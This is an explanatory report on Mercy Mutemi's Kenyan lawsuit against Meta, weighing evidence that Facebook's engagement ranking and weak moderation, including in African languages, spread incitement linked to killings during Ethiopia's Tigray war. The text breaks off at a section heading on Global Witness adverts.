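# Mercy Mutemi on recommender algorithms, amplification and violence in Africa

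## What does Mercy Mutemi argue, and how did the case reach a Kenyan court?

Mercy Mutemi is a Kenyan lawyer who works on technology and human rights. She founded the law firm Nzili and Sumbi Advocates, is executive director of The Oversight Lab, and is counsel in three Kenyan cases against Meta, the American company that owns Facebook. Two are labour cases brought by former Facebook content moderators. The third, the Ethiopia petition, concerns the 2020–2022 war between Ethiopia's government and forces from the northern region of Tigray. Her clients in that case say that Facebook's software spread calls to violence during the war and that Meta failed to take the posts down.

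Mutemi told Business Daily, a Kenyan newspaper, in October 2026 that she had started her own firm at 25, against the advice of senior lawyers. Her early cases were usually against the Kenyan state. Foxglove's *Mercy Mutemi, Nzili and Sumbi Associates*, a profile by a British nonprofit that supports her Meta cases, lists lawsuits over free expression, privacy, biometric systems and financial surveillance, and one that asks the courts to declare internet access a basic right. So she came to the subject of harmful posts from a background in free-speech cases. In the June 2025 episode of the Ctrl-Alt-Speech podcast, *Outsourced But Not Out Of Mind*, she criticised Tanzania's shutdown of the platform X in an election period as a way to silence political talk. She also said she joined the Meta litigation by accident, when British lawyers needed counsel in Kenya and someone put them in touch with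 her.

### Ranking, amplification and moderation

A recommender algorithm is software that chooses and orders the posts, groups and accounts each user sees. Under engagement-based ranking, it estimates how likely a user is to react to, comment on or share each candidate post, combines these estimates into a score, and puts the highest-scoring posts first. A furious comment can count as much as a grateful one. In 2018 Facebook added a measure called Meaningful Social Interactions (MSI) to its ranking. According to Open Society Foundations' *In Africa, Taking on Viral Hate*, MSI favours posts likely to draw comments, reshares and likes.

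Algorithmic amplification is the extra reach a post gains because the recommender promotes it, compared with the reach it would have had in some other feed. Suppose 50,000 people see a post under engagement-based ranking, and 20,000 would have seen it in a feed that showed the newest posts first. The amplification is then 30,000 people relative to the newest-first feed. The number would be different relative to another feed, such as one that hid reshared posts. Mutemi speaks of amplification in her interviews without naming the alternative she has in mind. This is normal in public debate, but it leaves the size of the effect open.

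Content moderation means finding posts that break a platform's rules and removing or restricting them, using software or people. It is separate from ranking, which affects how widely a post spreads while it is up, so a company can do one well and the other badly.

### The argument in steps

Mutemi makes the following argument most concisely in *The algorithm increases harmful content's reach*, an interview that the civil society alliance CIVICUS published in June 2025.

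1. **Ranking rewards provocation.** Facebook's algorithm gives priority to "meaningful" and "rewarding" social interactions, and in practice this promotes whatever draws a strong reaction.
2. **Incitement provokes.** Inflammatory, polarising and hateful posts draw strong reactions too, so the algorithm extends their reach. Mutemi thinks this looks like a feature of the system and not a bug.
3. **Meta did too little to catch such posts in Africa.** It used too few moderators, worked them under exploitative conditions, and failed to fit its algorithms and rules to local contexts.
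4. **People carried out the threats.** Hate speech, war propaganda and incitement spread unchecked during Ethiopia's war, and someone killed the father of one of her clients after users had targeted him on Facebook.
5. **Meta therefore owes redress and must redesign.** She asks for a fund for victims, working channels for escalating dangerous posts, and algorithms that reflect the risks and languages of different African communities.

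The first four steps are claims of fact and the last is a claim about responsibility, so the argument needs a premise to join them. Mutemi supplied one on Ctrl-Alt-Speech. Kenya's constitution protects freedom of expression but expressly excludes propaganda for war, incitement to violence and hate speech. She argued that posts of this kind go viral, that viral posts bring in advertising revenue, and that Meta made its decisions about the Ethiopian posts in Kenya. She said the question for the court is whether a private company may profit from violating human rights law in Kenya. Profit matters to this argument because it makes Meta more than a bystander to what its users write. She gave no figure for what Meta earned from such posts or from Ethiopia as a whole.

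Mutemi moves between two causal accounts. In the CIVICUS interview, she presents the algorithm as the first cause and says weak moderation makes things worse. On the podcast, she explains the Ethiopian killing almost entirely by failures of moderation. By her account, users reported the posts, and the reports went into a queue in Nairobi. The moderators there had about a minute per decision, too few colleagues who spoke the right languages, and rules based on how threats sound in English. She added that the rules missed early warning signs, such as calling people by the names of animals, which she compared with the prelude to Rwanda's genocide. She mentions ranking mainly as the reason a post goes viral and earns money.

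Amplifying a post and failing to remove it are separate faults that need separate evidence. If Facebook's software pushed a post to people who would otherwise never have seen it, the fault lies in the ranking, and proving that takes evidence about the post's reach. If Facebook left up a post that its own rules forbade, it would be at fault even if the feed showed the newest posts first, and proving that takes user reports, moderation queues and response times. A lawyer has good reason to plead both, since a court might accept either.

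Amnesty International (2023), an ally of Mutemi's, traced the harm in Ethiopia to a "surveillance-based business model", in which Meta tunes its algorithms to keep people on the platform so that it can collect data about them and sell targeted advertising. Mutemi agrees about the advertising, but she says little about data collection and talks more about who gets protection and who does the work.

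### From dangerous algorithms to digital labour

That concern with unequal treatment is clearest in the summary of Mutemi's conference talk, *Shaping Africa's Digital Future through Litigation*. She likened Big Tech's conduct in Africa to a colonial period and objected to "the export of inferior and dangerous algorithms to the continent". "Inferior" and "dangerous" are different charges. An algorithm that rewards provocation would be dangerous in Ohio as well as in Amhara, and if Meta runs the same design everywhere, Africans do not have an inferior one. The charges can both hold if "inferior" means that less money is spent on adjusting and policing the same risky design for African users. The summary supports this reading, since in it she blames the harm in Ethiopia on a failure to invest in both moderation and "the optimization of algorithms".

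In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced an end to third-party fact-checking, citing American free-speech protections. Mutemi replied in an Al Jazeera opinion piece that year, *African workers are taking on Meta and the world should pay attention*, that the countries Meta meant to push back against "have constitutions, too", and that many of those with colonial histories, including Kenya, explicitly prioritize fundamental rights. On the podcast she contrasted this with Section 230, the American statute that shields platforms from liability for what users post. She said the statute was one reason a suit over the persecution of Myanmar's Rohingya minority failed at its first stage in the United States.

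Over time, Mutemi has come to focus on labour as well as the algorithm. When Coda Story interviewed her, apparently in 2024, she asked in general terms whether digital products in Africa would be extractive or beneficial. The Al Jazeera piece is mostly about moderators as workers. In the CIVICUS interview, she urged African governments to use the continent's role in training algorithms as leverage for fairer systems. By April 2026, Owuor (2026), in *Mutemi*, reported her warnings about the exploitation of Kenya's AI workers, which she attributed to a wider system rather than any single company. She seems to have widened her argument more than changed her mind. She already saw poor conditions for moderators as one cause of poor moderation, and on the podcast she said that the badly built system that harmed moderators also harmed their home communities.

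### Who sued, and for what

Mutemi filed the Ethiopia petition on 14 December 2022. A photograph in Crisis Group's *What Facebook Does (and Doesn’t) Have to Do with Ethiopia’s Ethnic Violence* (2023) shows her at Nairobi's Milimani Law Courts, where she spoke to reporters that day. The petitioners are Abrham Meareg, Fisseha Tekle and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation that brings constitutional cases. Abrham's father, Meareg Amare, was an Ethiopian chemistry professor whom gunmen shot dead in November 2021 after Facebook posts had named him. Fisseha, an Ethiopian who worked for Amnesty International and lives in Kenya, says that false posts linking him to Tigray's ruling party made it unsafe for him to go home.

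According to Katiba Institute's *Court gives go-ahead for landmark case to stop Facebook spreading murder*, Mutemi represents only the two Ethiopians, and the institute has its own advocate. Foxglove supports the case from Britain. Amnesty International and several other rights groups are interested parties, a status that lets outside bodies with a stake in the outcome address the court.

The petitioners' claims are broader than Mutemi's interviews, and more exact. Justice L N Mugambi summarised them in the ruling of 3 April 2025, which appears in full as Kenya Law's *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025). They accuse Meta of breaching eleven articles of the constitution, and they attach different conduct to different rights:

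| What the petitioners say Meta did | Right they say it violated |
|---|---|
| Its algorithm recommended hate speech, war propaganda and incitement to users in Kenya | Dignity; freedom from violence and psychological torture |
| It failed to take such content down, and people died as a result | Life |
| It allowed posts that exposed people's private details | Privacy |
| It treated users in some countries better than users in Africa | Freedom from discrimination |
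| It exposed users to dangerous content | Health and safety as consumers |

The petitioners attribute the deaths to Meta's failure to remove posts, and they treat the people in Kenya to whom the recommender algorithm showed the content as its direct victims. This is more cautious than the public version of the argument, in which the algorithm itself leads to killing, and it gives the petitioners a fallback if they cannot prove how far ranking spread any particular post. They also plead that Meta benefits from giving such posts priority.

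### Meta's objections

The first obstacle was delivering the court papers to Meta. Nothias recounts in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* that the petitioners could not find an address for the company in Kenya, and in April 2023 the court let them serve it in California. They had also asked for a bench of at least three judges, which Kenyan law provides for when a constitutional case raises a "substantial question of law". Meta supported that request in July 2023, then withdrew its support that November through a different law firm.

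On 18 September 2023, Meta applied to have the whole petition struck out. Kenya Law reproduces the grounds, which Emma Pagan, a lawyer at Meta, set out in an affidavit. She said that Meta is a Delaware company with no employees or infrastructure in Kenya, and that a contractor had moderated posts there but stopped in March 2023. She also said that the events took place in Ethiopia, where the two Ethiopians had opened their accounts, and that the Kenyan constitution does not apply abroad. She added that a Kenyan court could not enforce orders about Facebook's algorithm.

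Meta also relied on its contract with users. Every Facebook user accepts terms of service that send disputes to a federal court in northern California or a state court in San Mateo County. Meta combined this with the doctrine of constitutional avoidance, under which judges decline to decide a constitutional question when ordinary law can settle the dispute. In Meta's view, the petitioners had wrongly presented a dispute between a company and its users as a human rights case.

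The petitioners answered that they were not suing over the terms of service, and that contract law offered none of the remedies they wanted. To link the case to Kenya, they pointed out that moderators in Nairobi had handled the posts about Meareg, that Meta sold advertising in Kenya and paid tax on it, and that the algorithm showed Kenyan users the same sort of content. Amnesty International's *Kenya* (2024) added that Tekle lived in Kenya and would face danger in Ethiopia.

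### The ruling of April 2025

Justice Mugambi refused to strike out the petition. He took jurisdiction on the narrowest of the grounds offered, which was that the case concerned acts or omissions of content moderators based in Kenya that might affect human rights beyond its borders, and that the High Court has the power to decide whether someone has violated a constitutional right. He relied on the less famous half of Mutemi's argument, about moderation in Nairobi, and not on advertising sales or what the algorithm showed to Kenyans. He dismissed the avoidance argument in one sentence and did not discuss whether a Kenyan court could enforce an order about the algorithm.

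The test was also easy for the petitioners to pass, because Kenyan judges strike out a claim only when it is plainly hopeless and must not weigh its merits while deciding. Mugambi found that the facts were in dispute and the issues serious, which was enough. He then certified the petition for a bench and named the questions that made it weighty: whether, and how far, social media platforms should answer for human rights violations that involve AI; whether Meta's systems deliberately discriminate between regions; and what jurisdiction a Kenyan court has over digital decisions made in Kenya with effects elsewhere, or made elsewhere with effects in Kenya.

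It is odd that the judge listed jurisdiction among the matters for the larger bench, because a few paragraphs earlier he had held that the case fell within the court's jurisdiction. Mutemi told CIVICUS that Kenyan courts had used constitutional rights to "pierce" the immunity that technology companies enjoy elsewhere. That goes further than the ruling, because Mugambi decided nothing about immunity and left the liability of platforms as an open question. She also said on the podcast that the place where people feel the effects does not matter, which is a fair reading of his reasoning.

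Amnesty International USA reported that the file then went to the Chief Justice, who appoints the bench, and that Meta asked for permission to appeal. In June 2025 Mutemi said she had not yet seen an appeal. In the autumn of 2026 the petitioners applied to add new evidence to their case, and Meta opposed them. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, wrote on 11 November that the High Court would hear Meta's arguments the next day and that the truce in Tigray had collapsed. Almost four years after the filing, no court had ruled on whether Facebook's algorithm or its moderators did what the petitioners allege.

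## Does ranking by engagement spread incitement, and does that lead to violence?

Mutemi says that Facebook's ranking gave provocative posts extra reach, and that people in Ethiopia died as a result. Leaked documents and outside experiments support the general claim about reach fairly well. There is much less evidence about the particular posts in the Ethiopia petition, and the claim that the extra reach led to killings rests mostly on what witnesses told the victims' families.

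### How MSI ranking worked

Lada, Wang and Yan (2021), in *How does News Feed predict what you want to see?*, described Facebook's ranking process from inside the company. When a user opened the site, the software gathered new posts from the user's friends, groups and pages, typically more than a thousand. It also brought back posts the user had already seen if friends had since started a discussion under them. After some safety checks, a quick model cut the pool to about 500. Larger models then predicted the user's likes, comments, shares and other actions for each remaining post, and the software combined these predictions into a score and sorted the posts by it. A final pass varied the types of content.

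Each kind of action had a weight, so in simplified form:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + the same for every other action

The weights became public in 2021, after Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, leaked internal documents. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, and Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, give the same figures for 2018 except on replies to event invitations. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare with no added text earned 5, and a "significant" comment or reshare earned 30. According to Metz, a comment was significant if it had at least about five different words. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a newsletter article, puts comments at 15 to 30 points depending on length.

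Suppose the software is choosing between a cousin's wedding photo and a post that accuses a local man of treason. The chances below are invented, and the weights are from 2018.

| Action | Weight | Wedding photo: chance | Points | Accusation: chance | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20% | 0.20 | 2% | 0.02 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 1% | 0.05 | 3% | 0.15 |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 0% | 0.00 | 1% | 0.05 |
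| Significant comment | 30 | 0.2% | 0.06 | 1.5% | 0.45 |
| **Score** | | | **0.31** | | **0.67** |

The wedding photo is expected to draw almost three times as many interactions as the accusation, but the accusation scores more than twice as high, and two-thirds of its score comes from comments. A comment defending the accused man would have raised the post's score as much as one threatening him.

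Facebook also discounted interactions between people who were not close. It multiplied the points by 0.5 if they only had a group in common and by 0.3 if they were strangers. If every interaction with the accusation were between strangers, it would score 0.20 and rank below the wedding photo. But a component called "downstream MSI" raised a post's score if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it again, which helped posts that travelled far from the people who posted them. The real system was more complicated than this example. Facebook used the leaked points to measure the feed's success, and the formula that sorted the posts was proprietary.

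### What Facebook changed

Hagey and Horwitz quote memos from Facebook's own researchers, who soon warned that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". They also report that one Polish party's social media team said the new ranking had led it to increase its share of negative posts from half to 80%. If the team's account is right, ranking affected what people wrote as well as what they saw.

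The best-known example is the "angry" reaction. Facebook cut its weight from 5 points to 1.5, then decided in 2020 to cut it to zero, according to Metz. Reason (2021) objected to the press coverage because "love" had also counted for more than a like, and users clicked "love" 11 billion times a week, against 429 million for "angry". That is a fair objection to the claim that anger was the main influence on the feed, but it doesn't show which posts benefited from angry reactions. Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to include misinformation and toxicity, according to a Washington Post report excerpted by beSpacific.

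Amnesty International's *A Death Sentence for My Father* (2023) lists later weights of 0 for "angry", 1.5 for a reshare, 2 for "love" and 15 for a comment, from a document that Amnesty dates to about the second half of 2020. If a like is still worth 1 point, and the reactions in the example are "love" for the wedding and "angry" for the accusation, these weights give the two posts almost equal scores, 0.25 and 0.26. If Amnesty's date is right, the 2018 weights were already out of date when the war began in November 2020. Comments still had the highest weight, so a post that started a furious argument kept some advantage.

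Amnesty also relies on an exchange from April 2020. Facebook was reducing downstream MSI for posts on civic and health topics, and Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed doing so more widely. She wrote afterwards that Zuckerberg would not launch the change if it materially reduced MSI. Amnesty treats this as evidence that he blocked protections for the sake of engagement. But Hagey and Horwitz report that Facebook was already making such changes in Ethiopia and Myanmar, and Amnesty itself notes that the document lists Ethiopia as a place for temporary experiments. Because of those changes, the exchange is poor evidence of what Ethiopians saw in their feeds, though it is good evidence of Meta's priorities.

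Facebook still ranks posts by predicted engagement. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description that the company updated in June 2026, lists much the same steps, including the shortlist of about 500 posts. The predictions help to select content "you're most likely to engage with". A companion page on suggested posts, *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, lists predictions of likes, shares, viewing time and screenshots. Neither page gives any weights, so an outsider cannot redo the example for today's feed.

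### The posts about Meareg Amare and Fisseha Tekle

Between February and July 2023, Amnesty's researchers interviewed six affected people and nine experts, and read leaked documents and press reports. Two of the six were the Ethiopian petitioners, whose case Amnesty supports. The research is valuable as testimony, but it is not a neutral audit, and Amnesty had no access to Meta's data on what users saw.

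On 9 October 2021 an anonymous Facebook page called "BDU Staff", with more than 50,000 followers, published a photograph of Meareg Amare. The post said he was hiding at Bahir Dar University, where he taught, and accused him of "abuses". Commenters called him a snake. The next day the page posted again, naming his neighbourhood and claiming that he had helped in massacres, stolen huge sums and assisted Tigrayan military incursions.

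His son Abrham reported the posts repeatedly from 14 October, as did some of Meta's "trusted partners", local groups with a special channel for flagging dangerous content. According to a Business Insider investigation that Amnesty cites, the partners also raised the posts in two video meetings that month, and Meta agreed only to monitor the posts.

On 3 November a group of men followed Meareg home from the university and shot him outside his house. He lay dying for seven hours while they threatened to shoot anyone who helped him. Six days later Meta published an update on its safety work in Ethiopia, which included limits on repeatedly reshared content. Abrham first got a response to his reports on 11 November, eight days after the killing. He says one of the posts stayed up until December 2022.

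The posts against Fisseha Tekle began before the war. His sworn statement of 2022, *2nd Petitioner’s Supporting Affidavit to the Petition*, describes one from 30 May 2020, in which an account with over 125,000 followers falsely called him Tigrayan and "accustomed to sucking Amhara blood". It drew about 3,200 interactions, including 549 shares. On 27 February 2021, an account with over 220,000 followers posted his picture with a slur, which drew about 2,100 interactions. One commenter wrote that Fisseha would "vanish like a thin air soon". Fisseha told Amnesty that when he reported such posts, Facebook either did not answer or replied after a long time that the posts broke no rules. He now avoids the Ethiopian community in Kenya, and his relatives in Addis Ababa have heard people repeat the accusations.

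### Did ranking give the posts extra reach?

Establishing that the posts were on Facebook doesn't require Meta's data. Amnesty prints a screenshot of the first one about Meareg, and Fisseha attached dozens to his statement with certified translations. Extra reach is harder to prove. Amnesty argues that Meta's algorithms "necessarily" ranked and spread such posts, since they decide what appears in every feed. But Facebook ranks every post, including the ones it puts last, so being ranked doesn't show that a post gained readers, which would require a comparison with some other feed.

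The interaction counts do not show whether ranking boosted the posts about Fisseha. The first post drew 3,200 interactions, equal to less than 3% of the account's follower count, and the second drew 2,100, or about 1%. A large boost could have produced these numbers, but so could followers who would have seen the posts anyway in a newest-first feed. Fisseha says he cannot tell how many people saw the posts, though friends and relatives told him when posts about him came up in their own feeds.

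Amnesty's strongest material on this point comes from inside Facebook. In 2019 an employee tested a limit on reshares and reported that it reduced several harms, including messages containing calls to violence. In an undated memo, a staff member judged that changes to "the mechanisms of virality" worked best against content that might lead to violence in crises like those in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia. However, Amnesty gives no effect sizes in either case, and resharing is partly the user's choice.

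The clearest outside test comes from Twitter. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the ten posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking put first and the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. The users then judged the posts in random order. This design measures amplification against a stated alternative, which the Ethiopian evidence does not do. The ranked posts were 0.47 standard deviations angrier than the newest posts and 0.24 standard deviations more hostile to political opponents. (By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.) Among political posts alone, the gap in anger was 0.75.

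Participants also valued the political posts in the ranked feed less than those in the newest-first feed. This weakens the common defence that ranking merely gives people what they want. A Meta official made that defence at a 2019 meeting with Ethiopian activists, according to Befekadu Hailu, whose organisation arranged the meeting. He says the official told them that users determine the algorithm, because they see more of the kinds of content they interact with.

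Ranking posts by what users say they want may not protect a minority, though. When Milli and colleagues reordered posts this way, readers saw less hostility towards their own side but about as much towards the other side. If most users in a region dislike one ethnic group, a feed built on their stated preferences could show them just as much hatred of that group.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) found that political posts on X drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. This was a side analysis, and again of American users. Still, Mutemi's premise that incitement provokes strong reactions, and so rises in the ranking, seems to hold generally but not always.

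Meta could settle much of this. A proper answer would need the number of people who saw each post, the share of them who followed the page, how they reached the post (feed, reshare, suggestion or link), and an estimate of how far it would have spread in a newest-first feed. At least some of these records exist. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, reported that a different Ethiopian post from July 2021 had received 5,000 views. Amnesty has no such figure for the posts about Meareg.

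### Did the posts lead to violence?

Abrham was not there when his father died, but neighbours told him that the killers had referred to the Facebook post "again and again". Abrham's account is second-hand, but if the neighbours repeated it in court, it would be substantial evidence that the post played a part. The police told Meareg's widow, Nigist Hailu, that the attackers had called him "junta", a term for Tigrayan forces that also appeared in comments under the post. The post may have led the men to Meareg, or it may have given people who already meant to attack him an accusation to repeat. Militants took over the family's house after the killing, so the killers may have had other motives.

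None of this is evidence about ranking. Someone in Bahir Dar who followed the page could have seen the post in a newest-first feed too, and one reader might have been enough. It is easier to argue that Facebook contributed by leaving up a man's photograph and neighbourhood than by promoting them. The same is true of Itsay Assefa, a Tigrayan businessman whom militiamen killed in late 2022. His daughter told Amnesty that, according to her relatives, the killers had repeated accusations from Facebook posts. Those posts dated from December 2020, so leaving them up for two years seems more likely to have contributed than promoting them early on.

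Facebook posts can move people to act in Ethiopia. In October 2019 the opposition politician Jawar Mohammed wrote that the government wanted to withdraw his police protection. Supporters gathered at his house, protests spread, and 86 people died in two days. The violence stopped shortly after he posted an appeal for calm. But Jawar was a famous leader with a mass following, so his posts would probably have spread even without algorithmic amplification.

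Piccardi and colleagues tested whether reranking posts can change attitudes. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X completed an experiment with a browser extension that left their feeds alone for three days and could reorder them for the next seven. A language model flagged posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hatred of the other party and support for partisan violence. One group saw 91% fewer of these posts than its control group, and another saw 23% more. On a scale from 0 to 100, feelings toward the other party warmed by 2.1 points among people who saw fewer and cooled by 2.5 among people who saw more. Both margins of error extend almost to zero. Piccardi and colleagues equate the shifts to three years or more of change in American partisan feeling. Anger moved by about 5 points in surveys inside the feed, but the survey afterwards found no effect on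 emotions.

During the 2020 US election, an earlier experiment by Guess and colleagues compared the usual Facebook and Instagram feeds with newest-first ones. It found no significant change in hostility between parties over periods of two weeks to three months, according to Milli and colleagues. The browser extension targeted hostile posts, whereas a newest-first feed removes them only by accident, which may explain why the results differed. Amnesty reports that Facebook was also using break-glass measures around that election, so the ranking tested may have been milder than usual. An experiment on individual feeds also cannot detect a change in what everyone posts, such as the one the Polish party described.

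None of these studies measured violence. They tracked average feelings among Americans in peacetime, while a killing depends on a few people at the extreme. An average shift of two points might include no change in those people, or a much larger change in a handful of them. The effect could well be larger in Ethiopia, where many people treat Facebook as a trusted news source and the prime minister used it to call Tigrayan forces "weeds" and a "cancer". It could also be smaller, since relatively few Ethiopians were online and the war gave people reasons for hatred unrelated to their feeds. The American studies make Mutemi's mechanism more credible, but they don't show how large its effect is in Ethiopia.

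### What Facebook does not explain

Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation and former Meta partner, offered the most careful sceptical analysis in April 2023. It traced the war to a constitutional dispute and power struggle between Tigray's leaders and the federal government, and said social media can amplify and accelerate existing tensions. It also noted that people use Facebook in wartime to share information that protects civilians.

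Crisis Group wrote that Meta had invested too little in Ethiopia and that its platform might still promote popular but divisive posts. But it argued that no algorithm could solve some of the problems. In a fast-moving war with few reliable news outlets, moderators struggle to tell an unproven rumour from a dangerous lie. Human rights groups had credibly accused several armed groups of atrocities, yet Meta had banned only one of them, the Oromo Liberation Army. Crisis Group could not establish why. It also could not judge whether Meta's later improvements had worked, because the company had not released the figures.

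Meta told Crisis Group that its rules forbid hate speech and incitement, that it invests heavily in finding such content, and that it employs staff with local expertise. It told Amnesty in October 2023 that it "fundamentally" disagreed with the findings and could not say more because of the litigation. Neither answer addresses how far ranking spread the posts. On ranking in general, Facebook spokesman Andy Stone told Hagey and Horwitz that it was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

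Mutemi's side could reply that Facebook can share the blame for a death in a war it did not start. The posts about Meareg also did not require difficult fact-checking. Whether or not the accusations were true, the page had published his photograph, workplace and neighbourhood, commenters were urging others to go and get him at home, and both his son and Meta's own partners had warned the company. And if Ethiopia lacks a strong independent press, the company whose site fills that gap should arguably take more care. These are good replies, but they support the complaint about moderation more than the one about ranking.

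Whether ranking counts as a cause of violence depends largely on the standard of causation. Amnesty uses the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights rather than Kenyan law. Under those principles, a company contributes to a harm if its conduct materially increases the risk, even if that conduct would not have been enough by itself. The petitioners would then have to show that promotion made an attack on Meareg materially more likely, but not that the killers found him through a promoted post. They would still need Meta's viewing records to show this.

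## Are African languages moderated worse, and is that discrimination?

Mutemi's second factual claim is that platforms invest too little in moderating African languages. She made it first about Facebook in Ethiopia and later about TikTok in Kenya. On TikTok, she said, "an algorithm trained predominantly in English" judges harmful content, although a huge percentage of Kenyan users are on the app in their mother tongues. By "algorithm" she means TikTok's moderation software, not the recommender algorithm that picks videos for the feed. *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20* (Chamisa, 2026) quotes the remark, apparently from a March 2026 Christian Science Monitor report that it draws on.

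### Two kinds of error

Moderation software typically estimates how likely a post is to break a rule, and removes the post or sends it to a human reviewer if the estimate passes a threshold. Software trained mainly on English makes poor estimates for videos in Luo or Kikuyu, so it can miss incitement and flag lawful speech for removal.

Suppose that 100 of a hypothetical 100,000 posts incite violence. Software that catches 90% of them and wrongly removes 0.1% of the rest removes 190 posts, 90 of them correctly. Software that catches 40% and wrongly removes 1% of the rest removes 1,039 posts, 40 of them correctly. The worse system removes more than five times as many posts, yet misses 60 of the 100 that incite violence.

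Human moderators can correct the software only if they understand the language. Bereket Tsegay, an Amharic speaker, moderated TikTok videos in Kenya, and his queue included videos in Luo, Kikuyu and Dinka. By his account, which Chamisa relays from the Monitor, he usually left a video up if nothing looked wrong and nobody had reported it, and he took it down if many people had reported it. Tsegay has an interest in the matter, since the Platform Cooperativism Consortium lists him as head of union organising at TikTok's contractor, Teleperformance. But another former TikTok moderator, Gadear Ayed, described much the same thing in research that the Mozilla Foundation publicised before Kenya's 2022 election.

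Tsegay's rule of thumb works badly in ethnic conflict. A call to attack a minority may draw no reports if only sympathisers see it, and an organised group can silence a critic if its members all report him.

Facebook has worked around the problem by machine-translating posts into English in order to moderate them. James Okong'o, a former fact-checker for the news agency AFP, wrote in Poynter (2025) about a document from the Haugen leak that describes this practice. In it, Facebook's own staff warned that bad translations could lead the company to remove harmless posts or leave harmful ones up. An animal name that marks people out for killing in one language might be translated into English as a mild insult.

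It is hard to attribute any one moderation mistake to language. In February 2025, Jackson Busolo, a Kenyan who posts in Swahili about politics, found that TikTok had removed his account. He appealed and got it back, but he never learnt why TikTok had removed or restored it. Chamisa offers this as an example of the language gap, and it may be one. His article is useful, but he has a commercial interest in the subject because he runs a company that builds moderation tools for African languages.

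He also describes Pauline Onyango, who posted in Luo for months and got almost no reach. If her experience is typical, it complicates Mutemi's argument. A recommender that gives Luo videos little reach would also give little reach to incitement in Luo, so smaller languages could have weak moderation without strong amplification.

### TikTok's removals in Kenya

TikTok removed about 360,000 videos in Kenya in the second quarter of 2024, about 450,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and 592,037 in the second, according to WeeTracker's *TikTok’s Uneasy Role In Kenya’s Online Debate* (2025). Removals reached 884,591 in the first quarter of 2026 (allAfrica, *TikTok Removes Over 800,000 Videos in Kenya for Platform Violations*, 2026), then fell to 750,185 in the second (Ngugi, *Commerce and Adult Content Dominate as TikTok Takes Down 750,185 Kenyan Content*, 2026).

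TikTok says it caught 99.8% of that last batch before anyone reported them. That figure is a share of the videos TikTok removed, not of all the videos that broke its rules. If the software caught 100 of 1,000 inciting videos and nobody reported the other 900, TikTok could still claim a rate of 100%.

None of these figures is broken down by language, and the breakdown by type of violation is global. Much of the enforcement has little to do with incitement. *TikTok Removed Over 820,000 Videos in Kenya in Three Months* (Njoya, 2026) reports that TikTok suspended 108,752 Kenyan accounts in the last quarter of 2025, 93,704 of which belonged to suspected under-13s.

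The rise in removals also has no single obvious cause. People may have uploaded more videos, the software may have improved, or it may have begun to take down more lawful videos. WeeTracker links the rise to political pressure, since Kenya's communications regulator had issued five demands in March 2025. Mutemi has reason to worry about that explanation, because she began by suing the Kenyan state over free expression.

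The most direct way to test Mutemi's claim would be to check which languages TikTok's software can handle and its error rate in each. TikTok told the Monitor that it uses technology and human moderators across many languages, but declined to say which African languages its AI tools cover.

### Facebook's spending and staff

The figure Meta's critics quote most is that 87% of Facebook's misinformation budget went to the United States. It comes from the 2021 leak, but advocates report it differently. A January 2023 Just Security article backing the Ethiopia petition says the 87% went to the United States and Canada together. Open Society Foundations, which funds Foxglove, says it went to the United States alone and the other 13% was for Africa, Latin America and the Middle East.

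That last part is probably wrong. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) described a 2020 summary from the same leak with a slightly different split, 84% for the United States and 16% for the "Rest of World", which included India and France. Meta uses the same phrase in its financial reports for a smaller group of countries, which may explain the confusion. This correction makes the disparity worse for Africa, which had to share the 16% with some very large markets.

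The 87% figure may have been a share of working time. Business Insider's *Facebook spent the equivalent of 319 years* (2021) repeats a Wall Street Journal figure of 2.8 million hours spent in 2020 on false or misleading content in the United States. If that was 87% of the total, about 420,000 hours were left for the rest of the world, equivalent to roughly 210 full-time workers.

The split is lopsided in every version, but it concerns misinformation, while the petitioners complain about incitement and hate speech. It is also six years old and comes from a year with a pandemic and an American presidential election.

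From 2019 the contractor Sama moderated Facebook for all of sub-Saharan Africa from an office in Nairobi, where its employees spoke at least 11 African languages, according to a report quoted by Nieman Lab. Open Society Foundations describes the hub's territory as eastern and southern Africa, with more than 500 million people. Gebrekidan (2024), who was a moderator there, writes that 260 moderators lost their jobs after Meta ended the contract in January 2023. If that was the whole team, it had about one moderator for every two million people, although far fewer than 500 million were on Facebook. Coda Story (2023) reports that Sama did the bulk of Facebook's African moderation, so the true ratio was somewhat better.

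Sama's team no longer does this work, so its size shows how Meta staffed moderation during the war, not today. Heyworth's student policy report *Wellbeing in Crisis*, which cites news from April 2026, names Nairobi and Accra as key locations for Meta's outsourcing but doesn't establish how many people work there or in which languages.

Just Security reports that Ethiopia had 25 moderators, who could cover 3 of the country's 85 languages. That is a startlingly small number of moderators for a country of 117 million people at war. The language coverage is less startling, because a few languages account for most speakers. Okong'o puts Amharic at more than 57 million speakers and Afaan Oromoo at more than 40 million. Good moderation in three well-chosen languages could therefore reach most Ethiopian users.

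CIPESA (2026), an African internet policy group, writes that platforms had limited capacity in Amharic and Tigrinya during the Tigray war. An Ethiopian disinformation researcher told Okong'o that Facebook's tool for finding claims to fact-check had rarely picked up anything about the conflict since he began watching it in 2021. Facebook's hate speech software may have done better or worse than this tool.

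### The Global Witness adverts

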